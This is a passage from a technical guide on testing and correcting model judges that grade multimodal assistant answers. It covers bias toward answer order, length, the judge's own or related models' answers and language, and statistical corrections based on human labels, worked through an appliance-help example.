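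Khan and colleagues conclude that comparing two answers is the most reliable format, but their results for the harmless edits weaken that conclusion. A good judge should react to errors and ignore paraphrases, but GPT-5.4 reacted to both almost equally often.

| Format | Errors that affected GPT-5.4's verdict | Harmless edits that affected it |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, basic prompt | 55.9% | 52.2% |
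| One answer, separate criteria | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| One answer with a reference | 81.3% | 76.0% |
| Two answers, basic prompt | 84.3% | 81.7% |

Asking GPT-5.4 for separate criteria seemed to help it catch many more errors, but it also reacted to more of the harmless edits. With several scores per answer, at least one is more likely to change. In the single-answer format, the measure also counts any change in score as a detection, even a rise. In the two-answer format, the judge may have tended to choose the original over any edited version, and the published figures don't show how often it did so when the edit was harmless. Some of the "harmless" edits may contain small faults that the reviewers let pass. A team that copies this test should count only drops in score and report the results for harmless edits beside those for errors.

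The miss rates for scoring with a reference are also somewhat too low, because the altered answer matched the reference word for word except at the error, which made the error easy to find. When the researchers used a differently worded reference, Gemini's misses rose from 15.1% to 18.8% and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%. Gemini's low rates also call for caution because Gemini wrote both the good answers and the errors.

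### Planted and natural errors

Planted errors can differ from the ones that assistants make. FOCUS changes one or two details in a polished answer. An assistant that mistakes a dryer for a washing machine may also get everything after that wrong, which is easier to notice. Some of the planted errors are also debatable. In 67 cases, the altered answer uses a broader term, as when "a woman in a Tesla" becomes "a woman in a vehicle". This is less informative but still true, so a judge that leaves its score unchanged isn't necessarily ignoring the image.

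Natural errors can be harder for a judge to detect than planted ones, because assistants tend to misread details that are difficult for models to see, such as a faint symbol, and the judge may misread them too. Planted errors need not involve such details. The share of planted errors that a judge misses is therefore a poor estimate of the share of an assistant's errors it will miss. It is better evidence of particular weaknesses, such as catching wrong numbers but missing wrong positions.

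### Testing the appliance judge

The team's judge outputs only ACCEPT or REJECT, so Bias-Deviation becomes the share of accepted answers that the judge rejects after a change. The team has to remove the reference answer from the prompt before running the test. If the answer and the reference are both "third from the left", the judge can accept the answer with any photo attached, and the verdict won't show whether the judge used the image.

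A photo of elephants would also be too easy, because a judge that detects an elephant may still fail to read a dial. If the team has photographed each oven twice, with the dial in different positions, it can ask "What is the oven set to?" and show the judge the second photo with the answer for the first. Suppose the judge accepts 40 correct answers with the right photo, then rejects 30 of them with the second photo. Its Bias-Deviation is 30/40, or 0.75, with a margin of error of about 0.13.

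To test the judge with planted errors, the team can put the reference back and take 40 other good answers. A person writes two new versions of each, one with an error that would matter to a user and one that only changes the wording. Half the errors should contradict the reference, such as naming the wrong programme, and half should be detectable only from the photo, such as saying the door light is on when it is off. The team can also add some natural errors from other models' answers to the pilot questions.

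In a made-up example, the judge rejects 19 of the 20 errors that contradict the reference, 9 of the 20 that can be found only by checking the photo, and 2 of the 40 reworded answers. This judge relies on the reference and seldom checks the photo. The team could try the step-by-step instructions, write fuller references or have a person mark every answer that adds details about the panel. The team should then repeat the test with new cases, since it chose the fix after seeing the old ones.

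The test also has to use the exact model that will mark the answers. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro differed greatly, so results for one company's model are a poor guide to another's. The newest judges in these studies are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A judge that misses errors about the photo can favour the assistant that makes more of them. If A describes the panel at length and gets some of it wrong, while B gives only the steps, the judge will accept more of A's bad answers than of B's, and A could win because of it. If A and B make such errors equally often, both scores will be too high by a similar amount.

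## Testing the judge for bias toward order, length, language or particular models

A judge that checks the photo can still favour an assistant because its answer comes first, runs longer or resembles the judge's own writing.

### Order

When a judge compares two answers, their order in the prompt can affect its choice. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the effect is strongest when the answers are close in quality, which is likely when a team chooses between two good assistants. The team should therefore have the judge compare every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time.

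Suppose both assistants' answers pass on 60 of the appliance questions, and the team asks the judge which answer to each question is better. The following results are made up for illustration.

| The judge's two verdicts | Pairs |
|---|---|
| A both times | 20 |
| B both times | 16 |
| Whichever answer came first | 18 |
| Whichever answer came second | 6 |

The verdict flips on 24 of the 60 pairs, or 40%. A would have won 38 to 22 if the team had always put A first, but would have lost 34 to 26 if the team had always put B first.

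A common rule, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to record each flip as a tie. A's win rate is then 53.3%, counting a tie as half a win, or 55.6% if the team leaves the flips out. The rule is supported by *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), which tested four judges on pairs of text answers where one was known to be better. The judges' first verdicts were right on 60 to 69% of the pairs that didn't flip, but on only 47 to 51% of those that did, which is no better than chance. Verdicts that didn't flip were still wrong on at least 31% of pairs, so consistency doesn't prove that a judge is right.

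The team should report how often the judge's verdict flips when the answers swap places, and which position the flips favor. If 18 flips favor the answer shown first and 6 favor the one shown second, the judge probably leans toward the first, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Some verdicts may also change at random, and the team can count these by running the same order twice.

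*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures only the lean, which is the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50%. In the example, the first answer wins 72 of 120 verdicts, so the lean is 0.10. Across 21 judges, the lean ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The researchers predicted that three reasoning models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, would score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did (0.038). A judge that flips often can still have almost no lean if its flips favor the first answer about as often as the second.

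Flip rates can be very high in small models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested 1,120 pairs and found rates ranging from 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

Whether a judge favors the first or second answer can depend on the task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which examined judgments of text summaries, GPT-4o-mini chose whichever summary came second in 273 of the 329 comparisons where order affected its choice. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), however, it preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The team therefore can't correct for a judge's order bias by subtracting a published estimate.

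Scoring one answer at a time doesn't remove all order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the criteria in a rubric changed which answer ranked first on 15 to 41% of prompts. The appliance prompt asks for "ACCEPT or REJECT", so the team can run its known cases with "REJECT or ACCEPT" instead and count how many verdicts change.

### Length

A judge is biased toward length when it treats length as a sign of quality without checking the content. Preferring longer answers isn't always a fault, because they often contain more useful information. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) suggests that models rely on length more when images are unclear. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 66.8 points higher on one set of questions when the correct option was the longer one, and blurring the images widened that gap to 72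 points. The model was answering questions rather than judging, but the appliance team's poor photos could have a similar effect on its judge.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, compares judges' preference for longer answers with people's. When people rated two answers as tied and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer one 68.7% of the time. People often preferred longer answers too, and two small judges favoured them slightly less than people did.

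Zou and colleagues measured length bias in judges that see the image. They calculated it as a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer was right minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one was right. GPT-4o's length bias was 32.9 points, smaller than its bias toward informative answers. Its length bias fell to 16.9 points when it first wrote its own answer to use as a reference. The appliance team's reference answers may also reduce length bias.

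To test a judge for length bias, the team can write four answers to each of 20 questions: short and right, long and right, short and wrong, long and wrong. The judge then compares the long right answer with the short wrong one, and the short right answer with the long wrong one. If it chooses correctly in 19 of the 20 pairs where the right answer is long and 12 of the 20 where it is short, its accuracy drops from 95% to 60%, a length bias of 35 percentage points. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes a harder version, in which the judge must choose between a correct answer with no reasoning and a long, persuasive but wrong chain of reasoning.

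A team can also adjust for length after judging, by fitting a formula to the verdicts:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × d

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers A's answer, and d is how many words longer that answer is than B's. The fit estimates b, the effect of each extra word, and a, A's advantage when the lengths are equal. Setting d to 0 gives the adjusted win rate, 1 / (1 + e^(−a)). If a is 0.1, b is 0.01 and A's answer is 50 words longer, the judge prefers A 64.6% of the time, but the adjusted win rate is 52.5%.

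This correction is fair if the extra 50 words are padding. But if A's answers are longer because they tell users to shut the door before starting the machine, the formula counts the benefit of that step as an effect of length and removes it from A's score. The formula also can't separate a from b if A's answers are always longer by about the same amount. With 60 pairs, the team should report both the adjusted and unadjusted figures and have a person read the pairs where the judge chose the longer answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also suggests cutting answers to a fixed length, which would be a mistake here because it could remove the last steps.

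### Preference for its own answers

A judge may prefer its own answers to another model's because they are better. To test for favouritism, researchers therefore look at cases where the judge's own answer is known to be worse. Even then, a judge that got the question wrong may choose its own answer because it can't recognise the right one, whoever wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for the judge's uncertainty when measuring self-preference. They measured how often a judge chose its own wrong answer over a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference. On a set of open-ended text questions, Gemma 2 9B chose its own worse answer 43.5% of the time, but the difference was only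 22.9 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 39.1% and the difference 6.8 points. Across their reproductions of four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

The appliance team could run a similar test on a judge from A's company, using 25 questions that both A and a third model had answered wrongly. If the judge accepts 10 of A's wrong answers and 6 of the third model's, only the difference of 4 is evidence of favouritism, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

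### Philautia-Eval

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, tested self-preference in models that see images. Their method, Philautia-Eval, has five steps:

1. Each of 12 models writes a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images, 54,000 captions in all.
2. Every model scores every caption, once with human-written reference captions and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.
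3. For each setting, the researchers average the scores into a table with a row for each model as writer and a column for each model as judge.
4. They standardise each column by subtracting the judge's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that lenient and strict judges become comparable.
5. They standardise each row in the same way, so that a writer whose captions all the judges like gains no advantage.

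A model's philautia score is the result for captions it both wrote and judged. Suppose a judge's average scores for the 12 writers have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and it gives its own captions an average of 85. Step 4 converts that 85 to (85 − 70) / 10, or 1.5. If the 12 judges' standardised scores for those captions have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the philautia score is (1.5 − 0.9) / 0.3, or 2.

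All 12 models had positive scores in both settings. Without self-preference, about half of the scores should have been negative.

| Model | With references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

Reference answers lowered self-preference in some models and raised it in others. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro captioned a picture of some wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there. It then gave this caption full marks, while most other judges scored it below their average.

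Some related models also favoured one another. Among the four models built on Qwen language models, 9 of the 12 scores they gave one another were positive. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, which reused parts of its training data or data from a later LLaVA model. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, although they come from different companies. Koyama and colleagues can't tell why because the companies don't disclose enough about how they trained the models.

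Philautia scores are relative, and with 12 judges they can't exceed about 3.3. InternVL's score is close to that maximum, so it rated its own captions unusually highly compared with the other judges, but the gap in actual marks could be small if those judges nearly agreed. One unusual judge can also distort the scores. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score with references rises from 0.49 to 0.93 without LLaVA-1.5, which had rated Qwen's captions very low.

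The method also can't fully separate favouritism from ability. A model that can read a faint sign may mention it in its caption and then rightly give itself credit, while judges that can't read the sign mark it as an error. The study covers only one-sentence captions by old, mostly small models. Its results make it reasonable to suspect self-preference in the scores for the appliance team's longer answers, but they don't show how many marks it would add.

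### Panels of judges

Koyama and colleagues propose combining several judges into a weighted ensemble called Pomms. They set its weights using 26,382 human-scored captions, far more than a small team could collect. One version combines five models, including InternVL, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and GPT-4o. It gave InternVL's captions a standardised score of 0.34, compared with the 3.03 InternVL had given itself. But it gave LLaVA-OneVision-7B's captions −0.90, replacing that model's preference for its own captions with a bias against them. The ensemble agreed with people slightly more than GPT-4o did on one caption set and somewhat less on another.

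A small team could instead take a majority vote among judges from companies unrelated to either assistant. If one judge favours A, the others can outvote it. But as with human raters, a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share. Two text-only studies from 2026 show that shared mistakes are common.

Both studies estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

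Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The panel is equivalent to k independent judges if their errors are unrelated (r = 0), and to a single judge if they all make the same errors (r = 1).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used pairs of answers in which one was known to be better.

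| Source | Panel | Error correlation | Effective judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine judges from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six leading models and five small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Kohli's nine judges together did barely better than the best single judge (71.8%). When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

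Choosing judges from different developers made their errors only slightly more independent. In Kohli's main test, errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different families. Adding small open models, as Hossain and colleagues did, made the errors more independent, but the larger panel was less accurate than the three leading models in that test. On a second dataset, about safety, the larger panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%).

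The appliance team can therefore use two or three unrelated judges to check for favouritism, but it shouldn't treat their agreement as proof. Three judges marking the same 100 questions don't provide 300 independent results.

### Language

A judge that works well in English may be less accurate in languages that are rarer in its training data. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) introduces MM-JudgeBench to test this and uses it on 22 vision judges. Gemini 3 Pro translated the benchmark's questions and pairs of answers from English into 24 other languages, while the images stayed the same. On the part with human-checked preferences from VL-RewardBench, GPT-5 was the most accurate and steadiest judge.

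| Judge | Average of 25 languages | English | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.3% | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.7% | 78.6% | 75.7% |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 58.8% | 62.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.0% | 50.2% | 40.1% |

Most judges did worst in Kazakh, the language with the fewest resources in the set. Order bias, the difference in accuracy between the two orders, also varied by language. For the InternVL models, it averaged 15.8 points in English and 31.2 in the other languages. A team that checks order bias only in English could miss a larger bias in another language.

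Some of the gap may come from the translations. When Laskar and colleagues used a weaker translation model, Qwen3-VL-32B's average accuracy fell from 68.8% to 58.1%, but the ranking of the Qwen judges stayed the same. A second part of the benchmark, on charts, uses GPT-5's choices as the correct answers, so it measures agreement with GPT-5.

The judge may also be stricter in some languages than in others. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) cites earlier work that found more lenient ratings in languages with fewer resources. If the appliance team added Polish, higher scores might only reflect a more lenient judge. To check, the team can have a fluent speaker translate 40 answers with known marks, including 20 bad ones, into Polish and count how many of the judge's verdicts change. If many do, people should mark the Polish answers.

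### A judge related to one assistant

Favouritism is the greatest risk when the judge is related to only one of the assistants, either because the judge's company built that assistant or because the assistant learned from the judge's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the second case in *Preference Leakage*. An early example is LLaVA-Bench (COCO), which used GPT-4 to judge LLaVA after GPT-4 had helped to train it.

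To test whether judges favor models trained on their answers, researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 text prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge comparisons between these students. For each pair of students, they calculated the percentage by which each student's win rate under its own teacher exceeded its average win rate under the pair's two teachers. The preference leakage score is the mean of these two percentages. If each student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other's, the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%.

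The score for students of GPT-4o and Gemini was 28.7% on one set of questions and 18.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which already reduces the effect of answer length. The score was close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama. It also depended on how close the relationship was.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
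| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3 to 22.3% |
| Same company and a similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same company but an older generation | 2.8% |

The second row shows that the bias can pass through an intermediate model with almost no reduction. The score also depended on how the student was trained, falling to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between the student's own answers.

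These scores can't show which teacher was biased, because the main experiment has no human labels. Two fair judges with different tastes could each prefer the student that learned that judge's taste. Style explains at least part of the scores, since the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style.

Telling the judge to be fair is unlikely to solve its bias toward models trained on its own answers. In a test with human labels, Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured such models than wrongly rejected them. The difference was 17.8 points with an ordinary prompt and 18.3 with a prompt meant to reduce the bias. A correction based on a separate set of examples lowered it to 7.3.

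Developers who use one judge during training can use a different one for the final test. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) does this but notes that the two judges may still share pre-training data. The appliance team has a harder problem because it can't see how A and B were trained. *Model Maps* (2026) proposes a standard way to document which models contributed to which others, which helps only if companies fill it in.

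The team should ask both companies whether they trained their models on the proposed judge's answers, and run a second judge from an unrelated developer. Suppose people would accept 72 of A's answers and 70 of B's, but B was trained on the judge's answers. If the judge accepts every good answer, plus 2 of A's bad ones and 7 of B's, B wins 77 to 74. Running the same judge again would probably give the same wrong winner. If the second judge puts A ahead, people should grade the answers the two judges disagree on.

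## Measuring the judge's errors against human labels and correcting for them

If people grade some of the same answers as the judge, the team can estimate how often the judge is wrong and adjust both assistants' scores.

### Three ways to agree with people

A judge can agree with people in its verdicts on single answers, in its ranking of the models, or in roughly what score it gives each model. The VisIT-Bench results show why a team should check all three.

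Bitton and colleagues also had text-only GPT-4 judge the 690 pairs of answers that their crowdworkers had voted on. On the 336 pairs where the crowdworkers were unanimous, GPT-4 matched them 93% of the time. BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to the reference answer, matched them 80% of the time, and always choosing the longer answer matched them 60% of the time.

The 93% agreement covers only about half the pairs, and those are the easiest. Agreement on contested pairs is lower, even for people. A randomly chosen rater from the five would match the majority on every unanimous pair, 80% of the four-to-one pairs and 60% of the three-to-two pairs, or 85% overall. A team should therefore also report agreement on contested pairs, alongside a figure for human agreement. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched people's choices on 68.34% of about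 55,000 text-only comparisons not filtered for consensus.

Bitton and colleagues report that GPT-4 ranked six models and the reference answers in the same order as people did. Their leaderboard from September 2023 differs slightly from that order, with mPLUG-Owl ahead of LLaMA-Adapter, but the rank correlation is still 0.96.

The scores themselves were much further apart. The table shows how often each model's answer beat the reference.

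| Model | Win rate, judged by people | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Adapter | 27.4% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA-13B | 26.23% | 18.53% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 14.7% | 3.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 12.4% | 14.1% |
| PandaGPT | 10.5% | 2.7% |

Bitton and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 is biased toward answers in its own style, since it also wrote the references. That would explain the four lower rates but not the two slightly higher ones. Chance may explain part of the gap for LLaVA, because the human figures come from only about 40 to 60 pairs per model. Chance is a less likely explanation for MiniGPT-4, which people rated level with mPLUG-Owl but GPT-4 rated 12 points lower. Adding the same number of points to every model's score would not correct these errors.

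### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Sensitivity and specificity describe the errors of a judge that accepts or rejects answers. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that it accepts, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. Suppose people label 50 answers about appliances as good and 50 as bad. If the judge accepts 45 of the good answers and rejects 35 of the bad ones, its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7.

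The judge's acceptances include good answers that it rightly accepts and bad ones that it wrongly accepts:

judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts bad answers as often as good ones. No correction is possible when J is 0.

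If the judge accepts 60% of assistant A's answers and 66% of B's, the corrected rates are:

A: (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.6 = 50%

B: (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6 = 60%

The judge scored both assistants too high because it accepted 30% of the bad answers and rejected only 10% of the good ones. These errors would cancel out if 75% of an assistant's answers were actually good, and above that the judge's scores would be too low. The correction widens the gap between A and B from 6 points to 10 because it divides the gap by J.

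That calculation assumes the judge makes the same errors with both assistants. If it is more lenient with B, perhaps because of B's style, its specificity for B might be only 0.6. B's corrected rate would then be 0.26 / 0.5, or 52%, and most of B's lead would disappear.

The same method works for grades, but it needs many more labels because with six grades the team has to estimate 30 error rates instead of two. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers graded by a judge that avoided extreme grades. The judge gave "weak accept" to about 312 papers when the true number was 250, and a correction based on 200 labelled examples brought the estimate to about 265. For a small set, merging the grades into "acceptable" and "not acceptable" is more practical.

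### The cost in precision

The corrected rate is less certain than the judged rate because the team has only estimated the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here p is the judged rate, t the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The judge scored n answers, and the calibration set, which both people and the judge have labelled, contains m₁ good answers and m₀ bad ones. For assistant A, with 100 scored answers and 50 calibration answers of each kind, this gives:

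variance = (0.0024 + 0.00105 + 0.00045) / 0.36 = 0.0108

The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 0.104, so the 95% margin is about 20 percentage points either way. Lee and colleagues also provide an adjusted interval for small samples, which runs from 28% to 70% for A.

If people labelled all 100 of A's answers instead, the margin would be about 10 points. This would take no extra work, because the team has to label at least 100 answers anyway to find 50 good and 50 bad ones. Even if the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, the margin with 100 answers scored by the judge would be 16 points.

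Scoring more answers and using a better judge both narrow the margin of error. The table gives the 95% margin for a true rate of 50%, with the same 100 calibration answers.

| Sensitivity and specificity | 100 scored answers | 1,000 scored answers | Unlimited scored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | ±20.4 | ±13.6 | ±12.7 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | ±14.3 | ±8.3 | ±7.4 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | ±11.9 | ±5.9 | ±4.7 |

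Human labels for 100 answers give ±9.8, so if people have time to label all 100, none of these judges is worth using. The judge in the top row can't match human labels however large the set is. According to Lee and colleagues, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for this correction to do better than using the same number of labels to score the answers directly.

None of the seven judges tested on text-only comparisons from Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another text benchmark. The Arena result may slightly understate the judges' accuracy because it treats each visitor's vote as correct, and people often disagree about such pairs.

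A correction based on too few labels can also make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by Arena win rate over 100 random splits of the data and counted how often they recovered the full ranking from human votes.

| Judge | Share of pairs used for calibration | Correct ranking, raw marks | Correct ranking, corrected marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
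| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw marks already ranked the models well, so with few labels the correction mostly added noise, though it helped when there were more. The raw marks did worse in the last row, probably because fewer pairs were left to score.

A judge is most useful when the set is large or when people would have to repeat the labelling many times. At two minutes each, one person needs about 33 hours to label 1,000 answers, and about 333 hours to label that many from each of ten models. The appliance team has only 200 answers, so people should label all of them for the first comparison. If the judge marks the same answers, the team also learns the judge's error rates for each assistant, which may help when the companies release new versions.

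### Sharing one calibration set between models

The largest saving comes from measuring the judge's errors on one model and reusing the figures for others. This is safe only if the judge makes the same errors with all of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what happens when it doesn't. If the team applies A's error rates to B, the error in B's corrected rate is:

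error = [t × (B's sensitivity − A's sensitivity) − (1 − t) × (B's specificity − A's specificity)] / J

Here t is B's true rate, and J is calculated from A's error rates. In the example where B's specificity is 0.6, the error is 0.48 × 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.08, or 8 points, the difference between 60% and 52%. If J were 0.2 instead of 0.6, the same mismatch would cause an error of 24 points.

Fiedler tested this on text-only exam questions from MMLU-Pro, comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. Because the exam has an answer key, Fiedler knew the true difference. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The judge for these results was Mistral Large.

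| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw marks | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Correction with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

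In biology, the shared correction turned a small lead for Gemma into a 33-point deficit, and its interval excluded the true difference. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's good answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, which made Gemma look worse, and the correction magnified that error. Using separate error rates for each model took twice as many labels and removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

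Fiedler recommends calculating J for each model and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. A low J means any corrected score is unstable. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the models shouldn't share a calibration set. In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, clear signs that corrected scores could be unstable and that the two models shouldn't share a calibration set.

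Sharing a correction between models isn't necessarily safe when the interval for the difference in J includes zero. In mathematics, that interval ran from −0.25 to 0.02, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a false lead. J can also be the same for two models because differences in sensitivity and specificity offset each other. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 for A, and 0.8 on both measures for B. J is 0.6 for both models, but applying A's figures to B would turn a true rate of 60% into 43%. The team should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately. In the mathematics test, the interval for the difference in sensitivity excluded zero.

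A small team may not have enough labels to detect such a difference. With 50 bad answers from each assistant, the margin of error on the difference between specificities of 0.7 and 0.6 is about 19 points, so the team would probably miss the 10-point difference that moves B's score by 8 points.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects a score without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of one model's answers, and the judge marks all of them. The team then measures how far the judge's average is from people's on the labelled answers, and subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the rest:

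estimate = judge's rate on unlabelled answers − (judge's rate − people's rate on labelled answers)

Suppose people label 40 of A's 100 answers and accept 20 of them (50%), while the judge accepts 24 of the same 40 (60%). The judge's acceptance rate is 10 points too high. If it accepts 39 of the other 60 answers (65%), subtracting the 10 points gives an estimate of 55% for A.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge's marks count:

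estimate = people's rate on labelled answers + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled answers − judge's rate on labelled answers)

If λ is 1, this is the original method, and if λ is 0, the judge's marks have no effect. The best value is:

λ = n / (n + m) × t(1 − t) × J / [p(1 − p)]

Here m is the number of labelled answers, n is the number of unlabelled answers, t is the true rate and p is the judged rate. If t is 50%, p is 60% and J is 0.6, then λ is 0.375. The estimate for A is then 50% + 0.375 × 5 points, or about 52%.

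*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods mathematically. Its variance formulas give the following margins for the appliance example when the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7.

| Method | 95% margin for A |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity, from 20 good and 20 bad answers | ±28.8 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | ±18.3 |
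| The 40 human labels alone | ±15.5 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±13.6 |
| Human labels for all 100 answers | ±9.8 |

The original method does worse here than ignoring the judge. PPI++ does slightly better, and Chen and colleagues prove that, for accept-or-reject marks and large samples, no standard method using the same data is more precise. But the gain is modest. The number of human labels that would give the same precision is:

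equivalent labels = m / [1 − r² × (1 − labelled share)]

Here r is the correlation between the judge's marks and people's. In the example, r² is 0.375, so the 40 human labels combined with the judge's marks are as informative as about 52 human labels alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests as a rule of thumb that a judge is worthwhile when r² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. At 0.4, adding the judge is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human labels.

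Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on three sets of 414 to 494 text-only Arena comparisons, using 10% of the human votes for calibration. The 90% intervals for a win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points with the sensitivity and specificity correction. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 calibration votes alone would give intervals of about 23 to 26 points, so the judges seem to have added no precision. Both judges were weak, with GPT-5.2's J at about 0.46 for one pair of models and 0.14 for another.

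PPI++ falls back on the human labels when the judge is poor, so it avoids the correction's worst failures. But an unrepresentative labelled sample can still skew its estimates. In Fiedler's biology test, it put Gemma ahead but estimated a lead about three times too large, apparently because Gemma did unusually well on the questions chosen for calibration.

### What each method assumes

| Method | What must hold |
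|---|---|
| Raw marks | The judge's false acceptances and false rejections cancel out |
| Sensitivity and specificity | The judge has the same two error rates on the calibration answers and the scored answers |
| Prediction-powered inference | The labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being scored |

All three also treat people's labels as correct, so they can't remove a bias that the raters share with the judge.

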